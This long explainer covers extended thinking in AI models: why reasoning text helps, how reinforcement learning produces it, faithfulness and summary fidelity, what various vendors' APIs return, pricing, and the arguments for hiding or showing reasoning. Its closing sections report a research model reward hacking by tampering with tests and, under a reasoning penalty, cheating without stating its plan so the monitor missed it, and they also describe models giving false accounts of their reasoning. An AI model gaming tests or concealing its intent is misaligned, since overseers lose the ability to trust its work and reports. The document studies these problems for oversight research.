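# Extended thinking and thinking summaries in AI models: what they show and how far they can be trusted

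## What extended thinking is, and the layers between a model and its reader

Extended thinking is text in which an AI language model works through a problem before it gives an answer. The name comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Other developers call it reasoning, and researchers usually call the text a chain of thought. The model may restate the question, try an approach, check a result and abandon a line of reasoning that fails. Chat products tend to show this text in a separate section before the answer, and readers can easily take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

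The thinking a reader sees may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Many products show only a summary written by a second model, and that summary may misrepresent the original. The full thinking is also an output of the network, and it may misdescribe the computation that led to the answer.

### Why text written before an answer can improve it

A language model handles text in tokens, which Amazon defines as the smallest units a model can process, such as a word, a phrase or a single character. The model produces one token at a time. It passes the whole sequence so far through a stack of layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each new token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has written.

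A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives it more to process side by side in each pass, but not more steps in a row. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that without intermediate text, the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. With T intermediate tokens, the limit rises to roughly T.

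*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, uses finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 as an example, and it is the kind of problem that benefits from extended thinking. Euclid's method divides 1071 by 462 and keeps the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Each step after the first needs the remainder from the one before. Once the model has written "147", it can read that number on its next pass instead of deriving it again.

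Li and colleagues also tested the idea on small transformers. A single layer was enough for addition modulo 2, which splits easily into parallel parts. Three other tasks, such as composing a series of permutations, are hard to split this way. Models without intermediate steps either needed a great many layers for these tasks or failed, while quite shallow models succeeded once they could write the steps down.

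Large models trained for general use show the same dependence. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the reasoning of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) just before the answer. Accuracy on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them. Shuffling whole sentences did not lower it, but the answer often appears somewhere in a finished chain, and a model can still find it when the sentences are out of order.

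The same paper proves more generally that, on a task that needs many steps in a row, replacing a model's reasoning with filler limits the model to what a fixed number of passes can do. The proof requires only that later tokens use earlier ones, not that the reasoning be readable or honestly describe anything. So the text's usefulness to the model is poor evidence that a person can take it at face value.

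### How training produces the habit

Asking a model to think step by step draws out some of this behaviour, but current reasoning models get most of it from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This method works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding.

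DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one such recipe in detail. For each question, the model in training (an early version called R1-Zero) wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against test cases, and also checked that the reasoning sat between the prescribed markers. The training procedure then compared each response with its siblings:

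advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, then, ignoring the format score, each right response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of everything in the right responses, including the reasoning, and lowers the probability of everything in the wrong ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, although training did not reward length, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its steps.

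Apart from the markers, the score doesn't depend on the reasoning. A response that reaches the right answer through a muddled or irrelevant passage gets the same score as one that derives it properly, and no part of the rule compares the text with what the network computed. As a result, DeepSeek found that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released R1 model, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. These changes made the text more pleasant to read but gave the model no new incentive to describe its own computation accurately.

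Anthropic has published less about its own training. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety document for a model released in early 2025, confirms that Claude learned extended thinking through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that the company did not apply its usual character training to the thinking text because it wanted to give the model as much latitude as possible. It also says that Anthropic does not know for certain whether the text represents what goes on inside the model.

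### One model that can answer either way

That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* calls it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. A hybrid reasoning model can answer at once or after extended thinking, so reasoning doesn't require a separate model. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could switch extended thinking on or off, and developers could set a limit of up to 128,000 tokens for the reasoning, called a thinking budget.

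According to the system card, the switch worked through a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) that gave the maximum number of thinking tokens, not by bringing in a different network with a different strategy. Anthropic found that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling improved accuracy by about the same amount.

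In one sample from the system card, the user asks for the chance of rolling at least one six with three dice. In its thinking, the model calculates the chance of no sixes, (5/6)³ = 125/216, and subtracts it from 1 to get 91/216, or about 42%. Its answer gives that figure and repeats the method as a numbered list. The user gets two accounts of the calculation, the thinking and the explanation written afterwards, and each could be wrong about what the network did. Anthropic showed the full thinking at the time. Its current interface returns at most a summary, and several newer Claude models do not let users turn thinking off.

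### Four layers and two links

Between a model and the person reading its display there can be four layers:

- The **internal computation** is the numerical activity inside the network.
- The **raw reasoning** is the full text the model writes before or between its answers.
- The **thinking summary** is a shorter text that a summarizer, usually another model, makes from the raw reasoning.
- The **final answer** is the response itself, with any explanation it contains.

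In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same list and warn that each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For instance, a summary might drop the hedging and backtracking in the raw reasoning and make the argument look tidier than it was. Their experiments cover only the first two layers, so the warning rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

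The model computes its answer from the question and the raw reasoning, without using the summary. In Claude's case, Anthropic specifies that a different model writes the summary and that the thinking model never receives it. Errors in the summary therefore cannot affect the answer, so a good answer is no evidence that the summary is accurate.

Someone who reads only the summary relies on both summary fidelity and faithfulness. Summary fidelity is how accurately the summary represents the raw reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately a stated account of reasoning, here the raw reasoning, describes what produced the answer. Either can fail while the other holds. In an invented example, a user asks for 18 × 25, and the model answers 450.

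| Case | What produces the 450 | Raw reasoning | Thinking summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both links hold | The written steps | 18 × 20 = 360, 18 × 5 = 90, total 450 | Split 25 into 20 and 5, then added the products |
| Summary fidelity fails | The written steps | 18 × 20 = 360, 18 × 5 = 90, total 450 | Multiplied 18 by 100, then divided by 4 |
| Faithfulness fails | A product memorised in training | 18 × 20 = 360, 18 × 5 = 90, total 450 | Split 25 into 20 and 5, then added the products |

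The user sees a sensible method and a right answer every time. Anyone with access to the raw reasoning can catch the bad summary by comparing the two texts. They would find nothing wrong in the last row, where the summary matches the raw reasoning perfectly. To expose that failure, a researcher has to interfere with the reasoning, for example by changing the written 360 to 350 and letting the model continue. The answer should drop to 440 if the steps produce it, but may well stay at 450 if the model has memorised the product.

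Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports something close to the last row in a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it used parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This shows that a model can compute by one method and describe another. But Claude gave this explanation after answering, while extended thinking is written before the answer, so the result does not show that extended thinking goes wrong in the same way.

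### What faithfulness is not

**Correctness** is separate from faithfulness. Claude's answer of 95 was right, but its account of the method was wrong. A model can also give a faithful account of its method and get the wrong answer, as when it writes 18 × 5 = 80, adds that to 360 and answers 440.

A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the written steps are valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step against the quantities the problem defines. All the reasoning in the training data was valid. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of that reasoning had sound form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. These models had about 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the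 percentage does not carry over to commercial systems. The study also tested only whether the steps were valid, not whether they faithfully recorded the model's computation. Invalid steps might still accurately record a flawed computation, and valid steps might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

**Legibility** is how well a human reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scores it from 0 to 4. Confused reasoning can score 4 if it is in plain English. Reasoning in a language the user did not write in scores 0, even if it is sound. The paper also scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, five reasoning models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and at least 95% for coverage on hard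 problems they had solved.

Those scores are high, but they do not measure faithfulness. The paper says nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. The paper uses only hard problems because a model can solve an easy one in a single pass, and whatever it writes may then be a rationalisation. When a problem needs more than one pass, the model has to do some of the work in the text, so the text is more likely to matter to the answer.

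**Monitorability** is how well a person or another model can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, so it depends on who is reading. In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model look for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal tied to one of its written steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals. This is some evidence, though statistically borderline, that the step played a part in the verdict. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the verdict and a reference answer, graded the analyses exactly right only 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis correct.

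Conversely, an unfaithful account can reveal a great deal. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a hypothetical example. A model receives a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its reasoning, it writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to the 16 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic still shows the reader where the answer came from.

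METR also ran hint tests, which plant a clue and check whether the model reports using it. A detector model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used one, and it correctly classified 96.2% of the runs without a clue. When clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning, the models often didn't mention them, but the detector still identified about 99% of the runs that used them.

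How often a model counts as unfaithful in such tests depends on how strict the definition is. METR distinguishes a strict standard, under which the model must acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed one, under which it only has to show every major step. The dream meets only the relaxed standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating silence about a clue as unfaithfulness, because this assumes a network's computation could be read out cleanly as a step-by-step story. The objection is strong when a reasoning text merely leaves something out, but it does not defend the model with the dream, which gave a false source for its answer.

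## What Claude, GPT, Gemini and open-weight models return to the user

How much of a model's reasoning a user sees depends on the model, the settings and the product. The rules change often, so unless this section gives another date, it describes those in Anthropic's documentation of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's of 22 November and Google's of 14 October.

Most of this documentation covers the API (application programming interface), which developers' programs use to send requests to a model and receive responses. Chat apps such as Claude and ChatGPT use the same models, but their designers decide separately what to show users.

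### One request through Claude's interface

Anthropic's documentation gives an example, from request to answer, in which a program asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The program limits the whole response to 16,000 tokens. It sets thinking to "adaptive", which lets the model decide whether and how much to think, and sets the display to "summarized".

The response begins with a thinking block. Its readable part names the Euclidean algorithm, lists the three divisions and ends with "GCD = 21". The block also contains a signature, a long string of unreadable characters that is an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning. The developer can store the signature and send it back but cannot read it. A text block follows with the answer, which explains the same method to the user under a heading.

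The readable part of a thinking block is a summary, though its clipped phrases and bare arithmetic make it look like a model's private notes. Anthropic states that thinking blocks never show the raw reasoning, whatever the display setting. Nothing in the text shows that a summarizer wrote it rather than Claude. From the text alone, a reader can't tell how much Claude wrote or whether it tried another method first.

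On six recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the API may refuse a request to write the model's reasoning into the answer and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

### Summaries, empty blocks and progress updates

The display setting has three values, which treat reasoning and progress updates differently:

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| "summarized" | A summary | A summary, in the same kind of block as reasoning |
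| "omitted" | No readable text | No readable text |
| "updates" (in beta) | No readable text | A summary |

Claude's newest models default to "omitted", which returns the thinking block with its signature but leaves the readable part empty. This doesn't reduce the amount of thinking. Anthropic says the main benefit is speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send the thinking text first.

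In a simple exchange without tools, an empty thinking block shows that Claude thought before answering and that the API withheld the text. When Claude skips thinking on an easy question, the response has no thinking block, whatever the display setting.

Progress updates are for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools, such as those for searching files or running code. Seven recent Claude models can write a short note between tool calls about what they just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, a user reports that a login test fails after an hour. Claude writes that the code never refreshes an expired token, and that it is editing a file to fix this.

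Anthropic describes these notes as written for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning, which makes them more like the explanation in a final answer than like thinking. The API returns a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two, rather than the note itself. Claude can skip any update, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, so a gap between updates doesn't mean that little is happening.

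When Anthropic withholds part of Claude's reasoning for safety, the API can return a redacted block, which contains only encrypted data. In 2025, Anthropic said it aimed to do this rarely, for topics such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. Users of Claude would see a message that the rest of the thought process was not available. The model could still use the hidden reasoning to produce its answer, and that answer could be harmless.

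### How Anthropic moved from full text to hidden text

In February 2025, Anthropic called the display of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full thinking a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons of continuing it with later models.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* announced that a smaller model would condense long thought processes. The company said this was needed only about 5% of the time, because most thought processes were short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted the full raw text could ask Anthropic's sales team about a "Developer Mode". Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes the company saying the change would preserve visibility for users "while better securing our models".

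The technical documentation described the change more broadly. A passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* says that the API returns a summary of the full thinking process for Claude 4 models. *Differences in thinking across model versions*, from Amazon Web Services, likewise lists full output for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summarized output for Claude 4. The broader and narrower descriptions could both be true if the system passed short reasoning through unchanged, but a developer would then have had trouble telling whether Claude or the summarizer had written a given block.

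The 5% figure does not describe current models. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still said that Claude provided "varying levels of transparency into its step-by-step thought process". The November 2026 documentation says that what a developer sees is "never the raw chain of thought". It also says that Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models give more detail in the first few lines, whereas Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first token.

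The default changed again with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). On that model and Mythos Preview, the API returns no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. On launch day, Willison announced an update to his software for using Claude, adding support for Opus 4.7 and an option to control the thinking display (*llm-anthropic 0.25*, 2026).

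Later Claude models have kept this default. A developer who never changed the display setting would have received Claude's full thinking in February 2025, a summary from Claude 4 that May, and a block with no readable text from Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That block still contained the full reasoning in encrypted form, so the model could use it in the next request.

### Summaries from OpenAI and Google

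OpenAI's API does not return the raw reasoning of GPT models that run on OpenAI's servers. A response can include a reasoning item with a summary field, which stays empty unless the developer opts in to summaries. Some organisations must also complete verification before they can use summaries with the latest models.

In OpenAI's example, the program sends a question about the capital of France at low effort and requests a summary. The answer is six words long, and the summary is more than 70. The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to reply directly.

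That summary sounds like someone thinking, but the model can probably recall a well-known capital in a single pass. Even a perfect summary would therefore show almost nothing about how the model produced "Paris".

OpenAI's approach has changed less than Anthropic's over the same period. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 and o4-mini were its newest reasoning models, says that users see only summaries of the reasoning, for safety. It includes a May 2025 response to the request "tell me a joke" in which the summary is empty, although the model used 128 tokens on reasoning before telling a one-line joke.

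According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a Gemini response contains "thought steps", each with an encrypted signature and, optionally, a summary. By default, the developer receives only the final output. Even with summaries switched on, a step may lack one because the model reasoned too little or because the thought was an image.

Setting names can be misleading. In an older version of the Gemini interface, "includeThoughts" returns summaries, not the thoughts themselves, according to Google's documentation of 6 September 2026. The same page advises developers who are disappointed by an answer to read these summaries to see how Gemini broke down the task and reached its conclusion. That works only if the summaries accurately represent the thoughts (summary fidelity) and the thoughts reflect how the model reached its answer (faithfulness). Anthropic claims only that its summaries preserve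 the key ideas. Neither company provides measurements on these pages to support its statement.

### Encrypted reasoning between requests

An API can return reasoning in a form that nobody outside the company can read, so that the developer can send it back if the model may need it again. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris. The model reasons about the question, calls a weather service and stops. The developer's program fetches the temperature and sends it to the model in a new request. If that request leaves out the earlier reasoning, the model has to continue without a record of why it called the service.

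The developer therefore sends the encrypted reasoning block back with the tool's result. The company's server decrypts it, and the model continues with access to its original reasoning. Anthropic requires developers to return these blocks during a task that uses tools. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a similar rule for Gemini's thought signatures in tool calls. In ordinary chat, Gemini accepts requests without the signatures, but its reasoning and answers get worse.

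OpenAI found that including the earlier reasoning improved performance on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, by about 3%. OpenAI can also store the reasoning on its own servers, and the program then sends only a reference to it. Customers that don't allow storage receive an encrypted copy. OpenAI says it decrypts this copy in memory, uses it for the next response and then discards it.

The model gets its full reasoning back, not the summary. Anthropic's server ignores any new text a developer writes in the empty readable part of a Claude thinking block, and the developer can't edit or rearrange the blocks within the latest response. A researcher therefore can't test faithfulness by changing a written step, such as the 360 in the earlier multiplication example.

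OpenAI removes earlier reasoning blocks when a conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). From GPT-6.2 on, editing an earlier part of the conversation can also cause reasoning to be removed.

Anthropic has comparable limits, some of which apply in only one direction. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's thinking blocks, but Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's. A conversation that moves from Fable to Opus therefore loses the earlier reasoning but keeps every visible message, so a user who scrolls back cannot see that anything is missing.

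### Open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model can't withhold the model's reasoning in this way, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can see the reasoning as ordinary text. DeepSeek's R1 puts markers around its reasoning, which let software separate it from the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write their reasoning to a channel called "analysis" and their answers to one called "final".

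OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models but provides it in its open-weight ones. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI describes this access as a resource for analysis and safety research. It also asks companies that host gpt-oss through one common type of interface to send developers the raw reasoning unless they exclude it. For another interface, OpenAI added a format that can include both the raw reasoning and a summary, which would let developers compare the two.

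The same guide tells developers not to show end users the raw reasoning, which might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead. Someone chatting with an open-weight model through a company's website may therefore see no more than a ChatGPT user does. To see the full reasoning, they would have to run the model themselves or use a service that shows it.

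### What the apps show

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, subscribers to Claude's paid plans could turn on extended thinking and read it in the app. *How to view Claude's thought process in extended thinking mode*, a short tutorial by the software company Guideflow, describes a later interface in which clicking an expandable "Thinking" section above the reply opens a summary. The tutorial is weak evidence for what the app shows today, but it is consistent with Anthropic's move to summaries.

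ChatGPT also shows summaries. According to OpenAI, a summarizer model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. If a step is missing from the summary, the model may not have written it, or the summarizer may have left it out as unimportant or blocked it as harmful.

An app does not have to follow the API's defaults. One app built on Claude Opus 5.5 might show a summary of the model's thinking, another might show only the answer, and a third might use the "updates" setting to show a status line while the model works. Whether thinking is visible depends on the app's design and settings, so a user who sees none can't conclude that the model didn't reason.

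### From token budgets to effort settings

Developers could at first control how much Claude thinks by setting a token budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (version of 24 September 2026) gives the minimum budget as 1,024 tokens. The budget is a target rather than a strict limit, and Claude may stop well before reaching it. A separate limit on the whole response is strict. Anthropic now discourages budgets on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the API rejects them for models from version 4.7 on.

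Adaptive thinking replaced the budget. The model decides on each request whether to think and how much, and the developer influences that decision through an effort setting. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, in its version of 31 October 2026, lists five levels:

| Effort | How Claude thinks |
|---|---|
| low | As little as possible, with no thinking on simple tasks |
| medium | Moderately, sometimes with no thinking on simple questions |
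| high | On most requests that benefit from it, and deeply on complex tasks |
| xhigh | More readily and at greater depth than at high |
| max | Most readily and deeply, with no constraint on length |

The default level is high on most models and medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No level guarantees that Claude will think on every request. In a task with tools, most of the reasoning usually comes straight after the user's message. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages the model to think.

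Developers using Gemini 2.5 Pro could set a thinking budget between 128 and 32,768 tokens, or let the model adjust it. Google introduced thinking levels such as "low" and "high" with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Basu Mallick and Schmid describe these levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees. OpenAI's effort settings range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. At any given setting, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

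These controls make the amount of thinking hard to interpret. Claude may think at length about a question on Monday and answer it immediately on Tuesday because the developer lowered the effort or because the question came late in a long conversation, rather than because Claude became more confident.

Users and developers can no longer turn thinking off on some top models. Anthropic's API rejects the attempt on Claude Opus 5.5, on Mythos Preview, and on versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. On Sonnet 5.5, a developer can turn off the thinking before the answer but keep progress updates between tool calls, if effort is set to high or lower. Developers can turn thinking off fully on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at the same effort levels, and on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 at any level.

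OpenAI rejects the "none" setting on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google says developers cannot disable thinking on Gemini 2.5 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Several other Gemini models have a "minimal" level that usually comes close to no thinking but does not guarantee it. The lowest level on Gemini 4 Argon is "low".

A developer who tries to disable thinking on Opus 5.5 gets an error message recommending adaptive thinking and the effort setting instead, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, still calls it a hybrid reasoning model, which is accurate in the sense that adaptive thinking lets the model answer some requests at once. But users could choose whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought before answering, and they can only influence whether Opus 5.5 does. This complicates research because nobody outside Anthropic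 can run the simplest comparison, which is to give the same model the same questions with thinking switched off.

The main differences among the current systems are these:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking text in the API by default** | None | None | None | Raw reasoning, if the host follows OpenAI's recommended convention |
| **Thinking text on request** | Summary or progress updates | Summary | Summary | Raw reasoning, and a summary if the host makes one |
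| **How reasoning carries over to later requests** | Encrypted signature | Stored or encrypted reasoning item | Stored or encrypted thought signature | Plain text |
| **Can the developer turn thinking off?** | No | No | No "off" setting | The guide to handling raw reasoning gives no such setting |

### Paying for hidden tokens

Developers pay for the raw reasoning even when they can't read it. AI companies charge by the token, usually more for output than for input, and they count reasoning as output. Anthropic doesn't charge for summarizing the reasoning.

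Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A developer sends a question of 200 tokens. The model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and a summarizer turns the reasoning into 400 tokens. All these numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the rules in Anthropic's documentation:

| Item | Tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 200 | $0.0010 |
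| Raw reasoning, hidden | 6,000 | $0.1500 |
| Thinking summary, visible | 400 | $0 |
| Answer, visible | 500 | $0.0125 |
| **Total** | | **$0.1635** |

The developer sees 900 tokens of output but pays for 6,500. Setting the display to "omitted" removes the 400-token summary, but the bill stays at about 16 cents. To spend less, the developer has to reduce the thinking, for instance by lowering the effort.

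The reasoning can also add to the cost of the next question. Many current Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, and Anthropic charges for it as input. If the user asks a 100-token follow-up, the model receives the first question, the reasoning, the answer and the new question, which total 6,800 tokens. At the invented price, that input costs 3.4 cents, compared with 0.4 cents without the reasoning. Many services offer discounts for repeated text, which would lower both figures. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 drop the reasoning from earlier turns, so Anthropic doesn't charge for it again.

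Hidden reasoning often accounts for most of the output tokens. In the joke example, OpenAI counted 128 of the 148 output tokens as reasoning. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, 312 of 348 tokens are thinking. In one of Google's examples, Gemini uses 297 tokens for thinking and 171 for its visible output. These are examples from documentation, not averages, and a harder task can need tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

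Reasoning counts towards the token limit a developer sets on a response, so a model may reach a tight limit before it writes any of the answer. The developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer first tries its models. Google also charges for thinking that is cut off by the limit, and advises lowering the thinking level instead of setting a small limit.

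Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report the number of reasoning tokens separately, so developers can tell how long the reasoning was even when they can't see it. In the invented example, the reported count is 6,000 tokens and the summary has 400, so the summary is one-fifteenth as long. The developer can't tell from the count whether the omitted text was repetition, a failed attempt or the step that decided the answer.

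## Why developers show, summarize or hide the reasoning

AI companies have argued both for showing their models' reasoning and for hiding it. Anthropic gave arguments for both when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its full thinking visible. Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided to hide the raw reasoning of its o1 models from users. Some of the arguments concern safety and others concern the product or competition, and the safety arguments don't always support the policy the company chose.

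### Anthropic's case for showing it

Anthropic argued in a post that users who can watch Claude think can check its answers more easily, and may get better ones. Users still get part of that benefit if the thinking is unfaithful. A reader who sees 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 5 = 90 can check the arithmetic whether or not Claude used it to reach the answer. But the thinking must be faithful for the reader to learn from it how Claude reached the answer, and Anthropic wrote in the same post that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their thinking.

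Anthropic also expected visible thinking to help alignment research, which studies how to make models behave as their makers intend. Its researchers had looked for contradictions between a model's thinking and its answers as a sign of possible deception. But they can read the thinking even if customers can't, so this is a better reason to keep the reasoning readable than to publish it. Publishing it also lets outsiders look for problems the company may have missed.

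The last reason was that watching Claude think is often fascinating. Some Anthropic researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics found its thinking eerily similar to their own, with many branches and repeated checks. This resemblance can mislead, because text that reads like a physicist's notes may not serve the same purpose.

Showing Claude's thinking had drawbacks. The thinking sounded more detached than Claude's usual replies and contained half-formed ideas, which some users would find frustrating. People trying to jailbreak Claude (get it to break its safety rules) might use the thinking to plan better attempts. Anthropic also worried that a model might deliberately hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that they would be shown, though the company called this concern much more speculative.

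In a footnote, Anthropic suggested a compromise: train a model not to reveal its thoughts by default, but to be truthful when asked about them. The user would then depend on the model's account of itself, which can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken claim that it carried the 1 shows. Anthropic's current interface resembles the restrictive part of this proposal, because it withholds the raw reasoning and may refuse requests for it.

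### OpenAI's case for hiding it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as factors in the decision to show users a summary. It explains only monitoring in detail. OpenAI argued that if the reasoning is faithful and legible, the company can read it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For this to work, the reasoning must be unrestricted, so OpenAI could not train it to follow company policy or please users. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see, so they would get a summary instead.

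OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer. It also selected several difficult problems and published o1-preview's chain of thought on them.

This explanation seems to conflict with another passage in the announcement, where OpenAI reported that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model values and principles. On a set of harmful prompts that included jailbreaks, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. The two passages are compatible if OpenAI taught the model how to reason about its rules but didn't penalise reasoning that broke them. OpenAI's argument depends on this distinction, but OpenAI did not draw it in the announcement.

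### How a penalty can remove the warning and leave the cheating

Raw reasoning can be rude, muddled or break the company's own rules, so a company that shows it to the public has a reason to clean it up. One way is to have a second model read the reasoning during training and lower the score whenever it finds something objectionable. But this penalty depends only on what the model being trained writes, so that model can avoid it either by giving up the bad behaviour or by no longer writing about it.

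Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds three times in ten, while tampering with the tests always works. The company then deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions tampering. With these invented numbers, the average scores are:

| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
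| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty gives open cheating a lower reward than honest work, so it should discourage some cheating. But silent cheating still earns the highest reward, so training will reinforce it if the model happens to try it.

OpenAI found both effects in an experiment. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks. The model received a partly written program and had to make all its tests pass, alternating between reasoning and actions such as editing files. GPT-4o monitored the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

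In one experiment, a monitor that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions was far more effective than one that saw only the actions. The model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning, with words such as "Let's hack". During training, it found two hacks that worked in nearly all the environments, and staff had to fix the bugs that allowed them.

They then lowered the model's score whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor, and compared the result with a model trained without the penalty. The penalised model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often. But when it did cheat, the monitor almost always missed it.

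In one sample, the model trained without the penalty wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a short function to a configuration file, and then did so. In another, the penalised model began with "Nothing problematic here" and spent several paragraphs looking for the cause of a wrong counter value. It then replaced the test's check on that value with a statement that does nothing. Its reasoning contained only a faint clue, a closing remark that it could fix the code or adapt the test.

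In this part of the experiment, OpenAI let the monitor see only the reasoning, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The reasoning had stopped giving a useful warning, but that does not mean the penalised model could evade all oversight. Anyone who looked at the edit would have noticed the missing check. OpenAI describes the change in the reasoning as the model hiding its intent, but we can't tell from the reasoning whether the model concealed a plan or had learned to cheat without putting one into words.

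The researchers recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. They found that light pressure could improve performance and behaviour, but urged extreme caution even then, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

### Keeping reasoning out of the reward without hiding it

The damage in this experiment came from the penalty, not from showing the reasoning to users. A company could therefore publish all of its model's reasoning and still keep it out of the reward. Anthropic partly did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it showed users the full thinking but left it out of character training.

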